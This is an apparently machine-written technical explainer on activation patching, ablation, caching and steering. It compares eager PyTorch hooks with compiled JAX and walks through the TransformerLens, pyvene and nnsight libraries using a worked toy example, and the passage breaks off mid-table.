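# Activation Interventions in Eager PyTorch and in Compiled, Functional Frameworks such as JAX

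## Patching, ablation and caching, and how eager and compiled programs differ

In an activation intervention, a researcher reads some of a neural network's activations as it runs, overwrites them, and measures how the output changes. Activations are the values the network computes between its input and its output, unlike its parameters, which are the weights learned in training and stay the same for every input. These interventions are a standard tool of mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain a model's behaviour by what its parts compute.

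How hard it is to intervene on a model's activations depends on whether the model runs eagerly or is compiled first. PyTorch, the Python library in which researchers do much of this work, runs eagerly by default, meaning that it performs each operation as soon as the Python code reaches it, so a few extra lines in the right place can read or replace a value. JAX, Google's library for the same purpose, can also work that way, but people who run large models in it usually compile them first. The compiler turns the model into a fixed program, and ordinary Python code does not run in the middle of that program. PyTorch also has a compiler, and the software that serves models to many users relies on it.

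### The forward pass, and a toy version of it

A transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, a list of numbers, for each one. Every layer adds something to these vectors. Its attention component carries information from one token position to another. Its MLP (multilayer perceptron) then works on each position separately: it multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function and multiplies by a second matrix. Leaving out a rescaling step, one layer computes

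```
m     = r + Attention(r)
r_new = m + MLP(m)
```

where r is the vector that enters the layer and r_new the one that leaves it. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026), a study of how interventions change a model's refusals, treats it as the sum of all the attention and MLP outputs. In *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) it is the main channel through which layers pass information to each other, which makes it a natural target for an intervention. After the last layer a final matrix converts the stream into logits, one score for each possible next token. Any named place along this path where a value can be read or replaced, such as the MLP output of layer 5, is a site.

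The MLP step is small enough to shrink to single numbers:

h = relu(2x + 1)

y = x + 3h

Here relu(z) is z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. The input x represents the residual stream, h is the activation of the MLP's only neuron, and the layer writes to the stream by adding 3h to x. The clean input is x = 2, which gives h = 5 and y = 17, and the corrupted input is x = 0, which gives h = 1 and y = 3.

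### The four operations

| Operation | What happens at the site | In the toy function |
|---|---|---|
| Caching | save h(x) for later | clean run: keep h = 5 |
| Zero ablation | h ← 0 | clean run: y = 2 + 0 = 2 |
| Mean ablation | h ← average of h over several inputs | average of 5 and 1 is 3; clean run: y = 2 + 9 = 11 |
| Patching | h ← value of h from another run | corrupted run with h = 5: y = 0 + 15 = 15 |
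| Steering | h ← h(x) + αv, for a chosen v and strength α | v = 4, α = 1; clean run: h = 9, y = 29 |

Patching takes the most steps. *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction* (2026), a paper on how vision-language models judge spatial relations, sets out the usual order. Run the clean input and cache the activation. Run the corrupted input with the cached value in place of its own. Then measure how far the output has moved back towards the clean answer. The measure there is a logit difference, the logit of the clean answer minus the logit of the corrupted one. The two inputs should differ in one key fact. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how models count letters, the clean prompt asks for the number of a's in "apple" and the corrupted one asks for the number in "ada". That study scores the result as

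restored = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

so that 0 means no effect and 1 means full recovery. For the toy function this is (15 − 3) / (17 − 3) = 12/14, or about 86 per cent. The missing 2/14 comes from x itself, which reaches y by the direct route without passing through h. In a real model the same thing happens whenever part of the relevant information bypasses the patched site.

Patching in the other direction, by putting the corrupted h = 1 into the clean run, gives y = 5, a loss of 12 out of 14. The two directions agree here only because the function is so simple. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) warns that patching clean into corrupted ("denoising") tests whether the site is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while patching corrupted into clean ("noising") tests whether it is necessary to maintain it. Suppose the output were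 the larger of two activations, both 5 in the clean run and both 1 in the corrupted run. Denoising either one would restore the output completely, but noising either one would change nothing because the other would still be 5.

Heimersheim and Nanda recommend patching over ablation in most situations. Ablation can insert a value that the model does not normally produce. Setting h = 0 is harmless in the toy function, since any x of −½ or less produces it, but the later layers of a large model may never have received a vector of zeros during training. The documentation of *reward-lens* (2026), a library for studying models that score other models' answers, therefore reserves zero ablation for cases where no contrasting pair of inputs is available. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* cautions that even a clean patching result is evidence of causal contribution under one setup, not an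 account of the model's algorithm.

A steering vector usually comes from the difference between activations under contrasting conditions. *Negative Before Positive* (2026), a study of emotional tone in language models, takes its vector from the layer that patching identified as most important. In the toy example, the equivalent vector is v = 5 − 1 = 4. Adding v to h in the corrupted run has the same effect as the patch. But for a new input x = 1, h is 3, and steering raises it to 7 while patching sets it to 5.

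For the programmer, though, ablation and patching are nearly the same operation. The documentation of graphpatch, a PyTorch library, explains in *What is activation patching?* that ablation usually means substituting constants and patching means substituting values from another run, and then uses the two words interchangeably. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of methods, likewise puts them in a single formula in which the new value is zero, an average or a target. Software for interventions has to read a value at a site and make the rest of the computation continue from a different one, and it has to do this many times. The letter-counting study patched every layer at every token position, which for a model of 32 layers and a prompt of 20 tokens would mean 640 patched runs per pair of prompts. *What Drives Representation Steering?* used a gradient-based approximation because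 direct patching across a dataset is inefficient. Researchers thus have good reason to want the compiled version of a model, which is fast but awkward to intervene on.

### Eager execution

In Python the toy function is three lines:

```
def model(x):
    h = relu(2 * x + 1)
    return x + 3 * h
```

PyTorch uses eager execution by default, so Python runs this code one operation at a time. At `2 * x` it launches a kernel, a small program on the GPU, which writes its result to a new array in memory. Another kernel adds 1, another applies the relu, and so on until all five operations have run. When Python reaches the last line, h is an ordinary array that any code can inspect. A researcher can put `cache.append(h)` between the two lines to save it, or set h to 5 to patch it. A hook, which is a callback that PyTorch runs when a given part of the model is called, lets the researcher do this without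 editing the model's source.

JAX without its compiler behaves the same way. Google's tutorial *Control JAX compilation with jax.jit* describes each operation of a plain JAX function going through Python and out to the GPU as it executes. This is slower than running compiled code because every operation has to go through Python and read from and write to memory. In JAX's *Just-in-time compilation* guide, a short activation function applied to a million numbers took 5.67 milliseconds one operation at a time and 0.66 milliseconds after compilation.

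### Tracing and compilation in JAX

The compiled version comes from wrapping the function in `jax.jit`. On the first call JAX traces the function: it runs the Python code once, with placeholders in place of the real arrays. These placeholders, called tracers, carry a shape and a number type (such as 32-bit floating point) but no values. The examples in JAX's *Tracing* guide make this visible with a `print` inside the function, which shows a tracer object where the reader might expect numbers. Each operation on a tracer goes into a record, the jaxpr. With the type labels left out, the record of the toy function looks like this:

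```
input a
b = mul 2.0 a
c = add b 1.0
d = max c 0.0
e = mul 3.0 d
f = add a e
return f
```

JAX assigns these letters itself. The value that the Python code called h is now d, so a program that intervenes on this value can no longer find it under the name h.

JAX then translates the record into a lower-level form and passes it to XLA, a compiler for numerical programs, which produces an executable for the GPU. Later calls with inputs of the same shapes and number types run this executable directly and skip the Python function, even if the input values differ. A new shape triggers another round of tracing and compiling, so in Google's tutorial, a function called on arrays of length 4, 4 and 5 prints its message only on the first and third calls. JAX also recompiles when there is a new value for an argument that the programmer has marked as static, because that value becomes part of the program.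 A steering vector passed as an ordinary array can therefore change between calls without recompilation, while a layer number passed as a static argument requires a separate compilation for each layer.

An `if` statement that depends on a traced value raises an error, because the traced value is a placeholder with nothing to test. The choice has to become part of the computation, for example through `jnp.where`, which takes a condition and two arrays and selects between them element by element.

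Tracing is also why JAX functions should be pure, meaning that their results depend only on their arguments and they change nothing outside themselves. In an example from the just-in-time guide, a function's first line appends its input to a global list. The append does not appear in the jaxpr. It runs once, during tracing, and adds a tracer to the list. A researcher who puts `cache.append(h)` into the compiled toy function gets one placeholder on the first call and nothing on later calls with the same shapes. JAX often cannot detect such side effects, so they may not raise an error. It provides explicit alternatives such as `io_callback`, which calls Python from the running program but slows it down.

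### Why an intermediate value may never reach memory

XLA optimises the recorded operations before running them. According to OpenXLA, the project that maintains XLA, the most important optimisation is fusion. OpenXLA's example is the sum of x + y·z over an array. Without XLA, this takes three kernels, one each for the multiplication, the addition and the sum. XLA merges them into one kernel, which keeps the intermediate results in registers, the small, very fast storage inside the processor, instead of writing them to memory. The saving is large because memory access is typically the scarcest resource on this kind of hardware.

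All five operations in the toy function work element by element, so XLA can fuse them too. If x holds a million numbers, eager execution writes five arrays of a million numbers each, including h. The fused kernel reads x, does the arithmetic for each element in registers, and writes y. Each element of h exists only briefly in a register, so memory never holds an array h that a debugger could read or a researcher could overwrite.

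A real transformer does not compile to a single kernel like this. According to Google's tutorial, a compiled function can still consist of several kernels. A value passed between kernels normally goes through memory, but the compiler decides where the kernels are split, and it may reuse the memory once nothing later in the program needs the value. The reliable way to see h is to return it as an output, with `return x + 3 * h, h`. XLA must then write h out, and the resulting program differs from the one that returned only y.

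### The same idea inside PyTorch

PyTorch's compiler, `torch.compile`, does more than JAX to preserve ordinary Python behaviour. *Dynamo Core Concepts* (2025) describes the compiler's front end, Dynamo, as an interpreter of Python bytecode, the low-level instructions into which Python translates source code. Dynamo collects the tensor operations into a graph, the counterpart of the jaxpr. The rest of the function, such as appending to a list, remains as bytecode that runs before or after the graph on every call. Here `cache.append(h)` still works, because the graph outputs `h` and the remaining bytecode appends it.

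When Dynamo reaches code it cannot capture, it makes a graph break. It compiles what it has captured so far, runs the unsupported code in plain Python, and then starts a new graph. PyTorch's example is a function that saves an intermediate result to disk halfway through. In the toy function, a graph break just after h would leave one compiled piece for relu(2x + 1) and another for x + 3h. Between them, h would be in memory, where Python code could change it. The compiler cannot fuse operations across the break.

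A compiled graph is valid only under the assumptions that held when Dynamo traced the code, so `torch.compile` attaches guards to it, which are checks that run before each reuse. *Inside torch.compile Guards* (Jain, 2025) lists the guards for a function with one normalisation layer and two additions. They cover the input's shape, the constants in the additions, the layer's settings and the tables in which PyTorch keeps its global hooks. If a guard fails, PyTorch looks for another compiled version whose guards pass, and compiles a new one if it finds none. After eight recompilations, the default limit, it stops compiling that function and eagerly runs any calls that match no existing version. In one of Jain's examples, a plain Python number added to a tensor becomes part of the program, so each new value forces a recompilation. A sweep over steering strengths would run into the same problem.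 Wrapping the number in a tensor avoids it.

After capture, the back end generates fused kernels much as XLA does. In *Introduction to torch.compile and How It Works with vLLM*, Govedič, Zou and colleagues report average speed-ups of 1.8 to 2 times on a benchmark of more than 80 models. Their inference engine, vLLM, serves a model to many requests at once and uses `torch.compile` by default.

Inference engines usually also fix the sequence of GPU operations in a CUDA graph, which records the whole sequence once and replays it with a single launch. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Foundry* that generating text takes many very short kernels, and launching them one by one from the CPU can take up a significant share of the total time. According to PyTorch's guide *CUDA semantics* (2017, last revised July 2026), every replay runs the same kernels on arrays of the same size at the same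 memory addresses. To process a new input, the program copies it into the old input's memory and replays the graph. For the toy function, the program writes 2 into the input buffer, replays the graph and reads 17 from the output buffer, then writes 0, replays the graph and reads 3.

Replaying a CUDA graph does not rerun the Python code that ran during the recording. NVIDIA lists this among the reasons that wrong results are hard to track down, since print statements and debuggers have no effect inside the graph. A CUDA graph does not itself fuse operations, so if the recorded kernels wrote h to memory and the program has kept a reference to that array, the program can read h after each replay. In PyTorch's own training example, the model's predictions, which are computed before the loss, remain readable in this way. The program cannot replace h in the same way, because the kernels that use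 h have finished by the time Python regains control.

### What immutability does and does not prevent

JAX arrays are immutable, which rules out the PyTorch habit of overwriting part of an activation in place. The JAX programmer instead builds a new array with the desired entries and continues from that one. This is enough for patching, because the rest of the computation only needs to receive 5 where it would have received 1, so immutability is a smaller obstacle than people who come from PyTorch often assume. Immutable parameters are even less of a hindrance, since an intervention leaves the weights 2, 1 and 3 unchanged. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* makes the same distinction when it calls ablation and patching transient interventions on the runtime state, in contrast to methods that update weights.

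The difficulty of intervening comes from the fixed program, not from immutable arrays. In uncompiled JAX, a researcher can stop between two lines and substitute a new h, even though JAX arrays are immutable. This isn't possible inside a CUDA graph in PyTorch, where tensors are mutable.

Immutability makes caching more laborious. A function can't save its intermediate results elsewhere, so it must return them to its caller, and so on up to the top of the model. JAX's *Ref* guide says this can feel heavyweight and describes a remedy, the Ref, which is a mutable array that compiled code can write to. A line such as `h_ref[...] = h` inside the toy function stores the real value of h on every call, but the line still has to be in the function before JAX traces it.

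The same condition applies to replacement, which needs no mutation at all:

```
@jax.jit
def model(x, v, patch):
    h = relu(2 * x + 1)
    h = jnp.where(patch, v, h)
    return x + 3 * h, h
```

This function is pure, and one compiled program covers most of the table above. With `patch` false and x = 2, it returns 17 and the cached h = 5. With `patch` true, it returns 15 for x = 0 and v = 5, and 2 for x = 2 and v = 0. None of these calls causes a recompilation, because only values change. To replace 2x + 1 before the relu, the researcher has to change the function and recompile it, because the program has no input for that replacement.

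## The case for hooks on eager PyTorch modules

The compiled JAX function above could replace h only because its author had written a `jnp.where` into it before JAX traced it. In eager PyTorch, a researcher can load someone else's model, attach a function to one of its modules, run the model and detach the function without changing the model's source code. PyTorch's *Modules* (2026) recommends hooks for this, including on third-party models.

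The parts in question are modules. A module is a Python object that holds some parameters and a method named `forward`, which does the computation. Modules can contain other modules, so a transformer is a module made of layer modules, which in turn contain attention and MLP modules. Because hooks attach to modules, the toy function has to be split up before it can have one:

```
class Neuron(nn.Module):
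    def forward(self, x):
        return torch.relu(2 * x + 1)

class Toy(nn.Module):
    def __init__(self):
        super().__init__()
        self.neuron = Neuron()

    def forward(self, x):
        h = self.neuron(x)
        return x + 3 * h
```

### Inside a call to a hooked module

When Python reaches `self.neuron(x)`, it runs `__call__`, a method that every module inherits from PyTorch. `__call__` runs the neuron's `forward`, with any hooks before and after it. *PyTorch hooks Part 2*, a post on PyTorch's developer forum, explains that hooks are possible only because of this intermediate step. Code that calls `self.neuron.forward(x)` directly gets an output but skips the neuron's hooks.

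PyTorch's own code, a copy of which appears in DeepTab's *Source code for torch.nn.modules.module*, handles the call in this order:

1. If there are no hooks, run `forward` and return the result.
2. Otherwise, run the pre-hooks. Each one receives the module and its inputs, and if it returns anything other than `None`, that value replaces the inputs.
3. Run `forward` on whatever the inputs now are.
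4. Run the forward hooks. Each one receives the module, the inputs and the current output, and if it returns anything other than `None`, that value becomes the current output.
5. Return the current output to the code that made the call.

For the clean input x = 2, a forward hook on the neuron that returns 0 gives y = 2 + 0 = 2, because the last line of `Toy.forward` uses whatever the call returns. A pre-hook that returns 0 replaces the neuron's input instead. The neuron then computes h = 1, but `Toy.forward` still uses the original x = 2, so y = 2 + 3 = 5.

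Hooks on the same module run in the order they were registered, and each receives the output as modified by the hooks before it. Suppose h is 5, and one hook sets it to zero while another saves it. The saved value is 0 if the zeroing hook runs first and 5 if it runs second. Registering a hook with `prepend=True` makes it run before the module's existing hooks. PyTorch also has global hooks, which apply to every module and run before a module's own.

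Older versions of PyTorch were stricter about forward hooks. *Modify output forward hooks*, a forum post from around version 1.1, quotes code that raised an error whenever a hook returned a value.

Registering a hook stores the function in a dictionary on the module and returns a handle. Calling `handle.remove()` removes the function. In PyTorch's example, adding a pre-hook and a forward hook to a small linear layer changes its output, and removing both restores the original values. Backward hooks can change gradients in the same way. A backward hook that returns 42 for every entry sets the input's gradient to 42 in every entry.

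### The toy interventions as hooks

Caching, ablation and patching each take a function of one line:

```
cache = {}

def save(module, args, output):
    cache["h"] = output

def ablate(module, args, output):
    return torch.zeros_like(output)

def patch(module, args, output):
    return cache["h"]

model = Toy()
clean, corrupted = torch.tensor(2.0), torch.tensor(0.0)

handle = model.neuron.register_forward_hook(save)
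model(clean)        # 17, and cache["h"] is now 5
handle.remove()

handle = model.neuron.register_forward_hook(ablate)
model(clean)        # 2
handle.remove()

handle = model.neuron.register_forward_hook(patch)
model(corrupted)    # 15
handle.remove()
```

`save` returns nothing, so the output passes through unchanged. Unlike `cache.append(h)` in the compiled JAX function, it stores the real value on every call.

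The usual complaint about hooks is that the `remove` lines are easy to forget. A hook is state attached to an object that other code may share, and it stays there until something removes it. Suppose a researcher steers the toy model in a notebook with a hook that returns `output + 4`. The first run correctly gives h = 9 and y = 29. If the researcher reruns the cell without removing the hook, the module has two copies of it, so h becomes 13 and y becomes 41. PyTorch raises no error, because it allows several hooks on one module.

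Python's `with` statement mostly solves this. The hook-handle code in Caffe2's *Python API* calls `remove()` when a `with` block ends, so the patch can be written as

```
with model.neuron.register_forward_hook(patch):
    model(corrupted)
```

and the hook comes off even if the run crashes. The interpretability libraries build the same protection into their own interfaces. It does not help when two jobs use one model object at the same time, since a hook that one of them attaches also changes the other's results.

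### Values inside a module

A more serious limitation is that hooks can access only a module's inputs and outputs. A hook on the toy neuron receives x and h but not 2x + 1, an intermediate value computed inside the neuron's `forward`.

Lloyd, who wrote another intervention library, gives the example of ROME, a method for editing facts stored in a language model, which needs the result of a multiplication inside the MLP. In Llama, Meta's open-weight model family, no submodule outputs that product. A hook can still read it because the next step happens to be a module that takes the product as input, but the model's programmers could have written that step without a module. Replacing the product is harder because the researcher has to change it everywhere it is used, and each of those places must also be a module.

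TransformerLens, a library for mechanistic interpretability, deals with this by adding more modules. TransformerLens' *The Hook System* describes its basic component, the `HookPoint`, as an identity module, which returns its input unchanged. Passing a value through one makes no difference to the computation, but it makes the value a module's output, so an ordinary hook can read or replace it. The toy model with two such points would be:

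```
class Toy(nn.Module):
    def __init__(self):
        super().__init__()
        self.hook_pre = nn.Identity()
        self.hook_post = nn.Identity()

    def forward(self, x):
        pre = self.hook_pre(2 * x + 1)
        h = self.hook_post(torch.relu(pre))
        return x + 3 * h
```

Now 2x + 1 is a site too. But someone has to write these lines into the model, and published models do not contain them. TransformerLens therefore began with its own transformer. TransformerLens' *transformer lens.HookedTransformer* explains that common PyTorch implementations make a model's weights fairly easy to access and its activations much harder. The class it documents, `HookedTransformer`, reimplements the whole network with a hook point at every activation of interest, and the library loads a published model's weights into it.

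What a researcher gains over bare hooks is mainly convenience, but a good deal of it. Every site has a name that is a plain string, so there is no need to search through nested modules for the right one. Patching the residual stream after layer 5 at a single token position takes a few lines:

```
site = "blocks.5.hook_out"
_, cache = model.run_with_cache(clean_prompt)

def patch(act, hook):
    act[:, 7] = cache[site][:, 7]
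    return act

model.run_with_hooks(corrupted_prompt, fwd_hooks=[(site, patch)])
```

The patch covers only position 7 because replacing the stream at every position would reproduce the clean run from that layer on. `run_with_cache` saves every site unless the researcher passes a filter, and `run_with_hooks` removes its hooks afterwards. But according to TransformerLens, hooks added by hand stay on until the researcher clears them, and the normal clearing command does not remove hooks marked as permanent.

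### From a reimplemented model to a wrapped one

Lloyd objected that this design is hard to maintain and requires upfront work for every new model. The project's maintainers came to much the same view. *TransformerLens 3.0* (Larson, 2026) calls adding new models the biggest pain point of versions 1 and 2. Each architecture had to fit into one unified implementation, so support lagged behind the field, and any difference from the original could cause bugs.

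The original is normally the version in Hugging Face's library, the standard collection of open models. `HookedTransformer` also deliberately departed from it. By default, it folded the parameters of the normalisation layers into neighbouring weights and centred some weight matrices. This suits certain analyses, but the activations then differ from those of the published model.

Unintended differences are usually small. TransformerLens' *Special Cases* reports a test on Mixtral, a model that sends each token through only a few of its "expert" sub-networks. At half precision, the errors in the logits relative to the default model had a standard deviation of about 0.002. Errors of that size would barely change a typical patching result, but according to the same page, a tiny error in such models can send a token to a different expert, and the error then grows.

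Version 3.0, released in April 2026, instead wraps the Hugging Face model in a new class, `TransformerBridge`. An adapter for each architecture identifies the embedding, attention, MLP and other modules, and the bridge places hook points with uniform names around them. At launch it supported 48 architectures and 9,000 models, whereas version 2.0 had started with roughly two dozen model families. By default, the bridge leaves the published weights unchanged, so its logits and activations match Hugging Face's, according to TransformerLens. Researchers who want the old folding and centring must call `enable_compatibility_mode()`. `HookedTransformer` still works throughout version 3, but the project plans to remove it in the next major version.

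Wrapping brings back the problem of module boundaries. GPT-2, for example, computes its attention queries, keys and values (the three vectors per token that determine where information moves) in one combined multiplication. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Model Structure* lists separate sites for all three, and for the attention scores before and after normalisation. To provide these sites, the bridge splits the combined result and builds the attention pattern itself. Some of the attention step therefore still runs in TransformerLens' own code, which could diverge from the original. Larson describes a verification suite that compares each adapter's outputs with those of the underlying model, which is a sensible check for this risk.

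Hook names can also be misleading. The same list describes `blocks.{i}.attn.hook_out` once as the residual stream after attention and once as the output of attention. These are different values (m and Attention(r) in the earlier notation), so it is worth checking which one the cache holds before patching it.

The bridge also lacks its predecessor's option to spread a model over several GPUs, a substantial gap for anyone studying a model too large for one GPU. According to TransformerLens's migration guide, the right replacement is still being worked out.

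### Interventions as data in pyvene

In TransformerLens an intervention is a Python function, so sharing one means sharing code. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *pyvene*, took a different approach, in which the researcher declares the intervention in a dictionary:

```
config = pv.IntervenableConfig({
    "component": "mlp_output",
    "layer": 5,
    "intervention_type": pv.VanillaIntervention})
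wrapped = pv.IntervenableModel(config, model=gpt2)
wrapped(base=corrupted, sources=clean,
        unit_locations={"sources->base": 7})
```

The base is the run to change and the source is the run that supplies the new value, so this patches the MLP output in layer 5 at position 7. Underneath, pyvene still uses "getter" hooks to save activations and "setter" hooks to overwrite them. But because the description is data, pyvene can save it to a file and upload it with the model to Hugging Face, where another researcher can load the same intervened model.

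Declaring interventions also makes complex combinations manageable. In one of the paper's examples, the base prompt is "The capital of Spain is". The intervention takes two activations from the layer-3 residual stream, one at "language" in a prompt about the language of Spain and one at "Italy" in a prompt about the capital of Italy, and puts both into the base run at the same positions. "Italian" then appears among the model's five most likely next tokens. With bare hooks, the researcher would have to run each source, track the saved values and write them into the right places by hand.

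Interventions in pyvene can also contain trainable parameters, since PyTorch computes gradients through whatever a hook does. Wu and colleagues used this to look for gender in Pythia-6.9B, an open language model, with prompts such as "Sarah walked because she". They trained an intervention to find a single direction in the activations along which swapping values between a male-name prompt and a female-name prompt also swapped the pronoun. It succeeded at relatively few layers and positions, while a linear probe, a simple classifier that only reads the activations, scored 100 per cent at almost all of them. The information was present at many sites where the model did not appear to use it, and reading activations alone would not have revealed this.

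The paper's claim that plain hooks fail on recurrent networks is less convincing. These networks call the same module once per time step, so a hook on it runs at every step. Wu and colleagues' library, pyvene, keeps a counter for each hook and intervenes only at the chosen step. This is useful, but a researcher can put a counter in an ordinary hook too. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that pyvene's generality makes it less computationally efficient, and they leave scaling to several GPUs for future work.

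### The argument from interactive research

The best reason to prefer hooks has less to do with any library than with how this research goes. Early in a project the researcher does not know which site matters or what the values there look like, and each answer suggests a new question. Hooks make these questions cheap to ask. A `print(output)` inside a hook on the clean run shows the number 5, where the same line in a function under `jax.jit` would show a tracer. A hook can also act on what it finds:

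```
def pause(module, args, output):
    if output > 4:
        breakpoint()
```

On the corrupted run, h is 1 and the program keeps running. On the clean run, h is 5, so Python's debugger pauses the program in the middle of the forward pass. The researcher can inspect x and h, try a calculation on them and then let the model continue. In a compiled JAX function, the `if` would raise an error during tracing. The hook can also run any other Python code, such as code that writes the activation to disk, plots it, or passes it to a second model and uses that model's output as the replacement.

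Eager PyTorch also makes it easy to change an experiment. It can run a longer prompt or intervene at a new site immediately, whereas `jax.jit` would have to recompile. In about 20 lines of code, Wu and colleagues repeated a well-known experiment that traces where GPT2-XL recalls a fact. They corrupted the subject's name with noise, then restored clean activations around one layer and token position at a time to see which ones brought the answer back. Each run restored a single layer for the residual stream, or a window of up to ten layers centred on the chosen one for the MLP and attention. With 48 layers and 7 positions, this makes 336 runs for each type of component, and their loop sets up new hooks for every run. A JAX function that took the layer as a static argument would compile 48 times, once per layer.

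Hooks are most useful while the experiment is still changing. In that example, once the researcher has settled on the 336 runs, they all have the same shape, and a program with the necessary inputs built in could compile once and do them faster. Much of the benefit also comes from eager execution itself, since JAX without its compiler also lets the researcher print values and use a debugger. PyTorch adds the common `__call__` method, which gives every module in every model a place to attach a function.

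PyTorch also has most of the published tools and models. In *TDHook*, Poupart (2025) compares seven interpretability libraries for PyTorch, including TransformerLens, pyvene and nnsight, and notes that most such frameworks rely on PyTorch's hooks at their core. The comparison was limited to PyTorch tools, so it doesn't show how much exists elsewhere. Still, a researcher who wants to repeat a published experiment on one of the 9,000 models that TransformerBridge accepts can often start from existing hook code and have a first result the same afternoon. If a model exists only in JAX, someone would first have to port it to PyTorch and check that the port computes the same thing.

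## The case for describing an intervention first and executing it later

TensorFlow 1, the first major version of Google's earlier machine learning library, ran every model as a fixed graph and still let a caller read or replace the values inside it. The programmer built the graph first and then ran it through a session. Each call to `run` named the tensors to fetch, meaning those whose values the caller wanted back. The same call could feed values to other tensors by name. Callers mostly used feeds to supply the input, but a feed could also override an intermediate value:

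```
x = tf.placeholder(tf.float32, name="x")
h = tf.nn.relu(2 * x + 1, name="h")
y = tf.add(x, 3 * h, name="y")

with tf.Session() as sess:
    sess.run("h:0", {"x:0": 2.0})                # 5
    sess.run("y:0", {"x:0": 0.0, "h:0": 5.0})    # 15
```

The first call to `run` caches h, and the second patches it. In the second call, TensorFlow skips the operations that would have computed h, since nothing needs them. Callers can feed almost any tensor in the graph, so the model's author doesn't have to plan for the patch, unlike whoever writes the JAX function with `jnp.where`. Users can therefore intervene on a fixed graph if the software running it lets them read and replace intermediate values.

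But a feed had to be a finished value. To add 4 to h, the caller had to fetch h, do the addition in Python and run the graph again with the result, 9, as the feed, or else add new operations to the graph. nnsight, a PyTorch library from a team at Northeastern University, lets the researcher describe the calculation ("take h, add 4, put it back") and carries it out during the run.

### Recording the intervention

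Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, represent an intervention as a small graph of its own, which nnsight combines with the model's computation. This is deferred execution: the researcher's code first produces a description, and the calculation happens later. With the `Toy` module from the previous section, steering looks like this:

```
from nnsight import NNsight

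toy = NNsight(Toy())
clean, corrupted = torch.tensor([2.0]), torch.tensor([0.0])

with toy.trace(clean):
    toy.neuron.output = toy.neuron.output + 4
    y = toy.output.save()
```

In the version that the paper describes, the lines inside the `with` block do not touch a real activation. `toy.neuron.output` returns a proxy, which stands for a value that the model has yet to compute. Adding 4 to the proxy produces another proxy and adds a node to the intervention graph. By the end of the block, nnsight has a record along these lines:

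```
a = output of neuron
b = add a 4
set output of neuron to b
c = output of model
save c
```

The record looks like a jaxpr, but it contains only the researcher's operations, not the model's. When the block ends, nnsight attaches hooks to the modules named in the record and runs the model. The neuron's hook triggers the first part of the record, so a becomes 5, b becomes 9, and 9 replaces the neuron's output. `Toy.forward` then computes 2 + 27 = 29, and the hook on the whole model saves the result. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues call this process interleaving. nnsight deletes each value once no later node needs it, but `.save()` keeps a value by adding a node that never releases it. After the run, nnsight removes its hooks, so the researcher doesn't have to remember to do it.

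The paper also gives a formal definition. The model's computation graph is C = (V, A, E), where V contains the values, A the operations and E the edges between them. The intervention has a graph of the same kind, C′ = (V′, A′, E′), and two sets of edges connect it to the model:

getters: G ⊆ V × A′

setters: S ⊆ V′ × A

A getter passes a value from the model to the intervention, here from h to the addition. A setter passes a result back, here from h + 4 to the calculation of y. The combined graph must not contain a cycle, so an intervention cannot read y and use it to change h in the same run. In nnsight the model's operations are its PyTorch modules, so this version reached values at module boundaries, as hooks do.

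The patch from the corrupted run needs two traces:

```
with toy.trace(clean):
    h_clean = toy.neuron.output.save()

with toy.trace(corrupted):
    toy.neuron.output = h_clean
    y = toy.output.save()       # 15
```

Both prompts can also share one forward pass. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues give Llama-3.1-8B a batch of two prompts, one about the city where the Colosseum is and one about the city where the Louvre is. One line of code copies the output of layer 5 at the last token of "Colosseum" to the last token of "Louvre". The model's answer for the Louvre changes from Paris to Rome.

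The paper shows the same experiment written with an ordinary PyTorch hook, which takes only a few more lines. The graph doesn't make a local experiment faster either. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues timed activation patching on a batch of 32 prompts, using a machine with four H100 GPUs. For Llama-3.1-8B, nnsight took 0.335 seconds, TransformerLens 0.332, pyvene 0.348 and baukit, an older hook library, 0.352. TransformerLens was slower on GPT2-XL, taking 0.205 seconds while the others took about 0.073, and it took three to four times as long as nnsight to load the two larger models. The paper concludes that researchers with their own GPUs should choose a library by its features and convenience.

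### One copy of the model for many researchers

The advantage of a recorded graph is that the researcher can send it to another computer. If the researcher writes `toy.trace(clean, remote=True)` with a hosted model in place of the toy, nnsight converts the graph to JSON, a text format. It then sends the graph and the prompt to the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a service that keeps open models loaded on a GPU cluster. The researcher's machine holds only the model's structure and the shapes of its parameters, not their values.

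NDIF's largest example is Llama 3.1 405B. At two bytes per parameter, its weights take up about 810 GB, slightly more than ten 80 GB GPUs can hold. NDIF therefore splits each layer's weights across many GPUs and sends the complete intervention graph to every part of the model. When the graph uses an activation spread over several GPUs, NDIF gathers the pieces into one ordinary tensor, applies the researcher's operations and splits the result again. The researcher doesn't have to know how the model is divided, as someone writing hooks by hand would.

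The cluster returns only saved values. A researcher who patches a model and wants the logit difference can include the subtraction in the graph and receive one number per prompt instead of the activations. nnsight can also group several traces into a session and send them as one request. In the patch above, h_clean would then pass from the first run to the second without being sent over the internet.

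The strongest argument for the design is that research groups can share hardware. Twenty groups that want to patch a 405-billion-parameter model can send graphs to one cluster that someone else maintains, instead of each renting a cluster and learning to run it. Apart from module names, the experiment is the same few lines of code that they tested on a small model on a laptop. Because the graph is a file, they can also store it, version it and give it to another group to repeat the experiment.

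Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues found some evidence of this need. They examined 184 papers on the internals of open models and recorded the largest model in each. Of the papers since February 2023, 60.6 per cent studied models that scored below 40 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores 25 per cent. In 2019–2020, the median publicly released model was 2.7 times the size of the median model studied, and by 2024 it was 10.3 times the size. The survey cannot separate lack of access from other motives, such as small models being quicker to analyse, but preference alone is unlikely to explain a tenfold gap.

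The remote benchmarks used the same patching task with 128 repetitions. They compared a cluster node of the researcher's own with NDIF, for models from 125 million to 70 billion parameters. All times are in seconds:

| Model | Loading, own node | Loading, NDIF | Patching, own node | Patching, NDIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 0.64 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.54 |
| OPT-6.7B | 3.47 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.55 |
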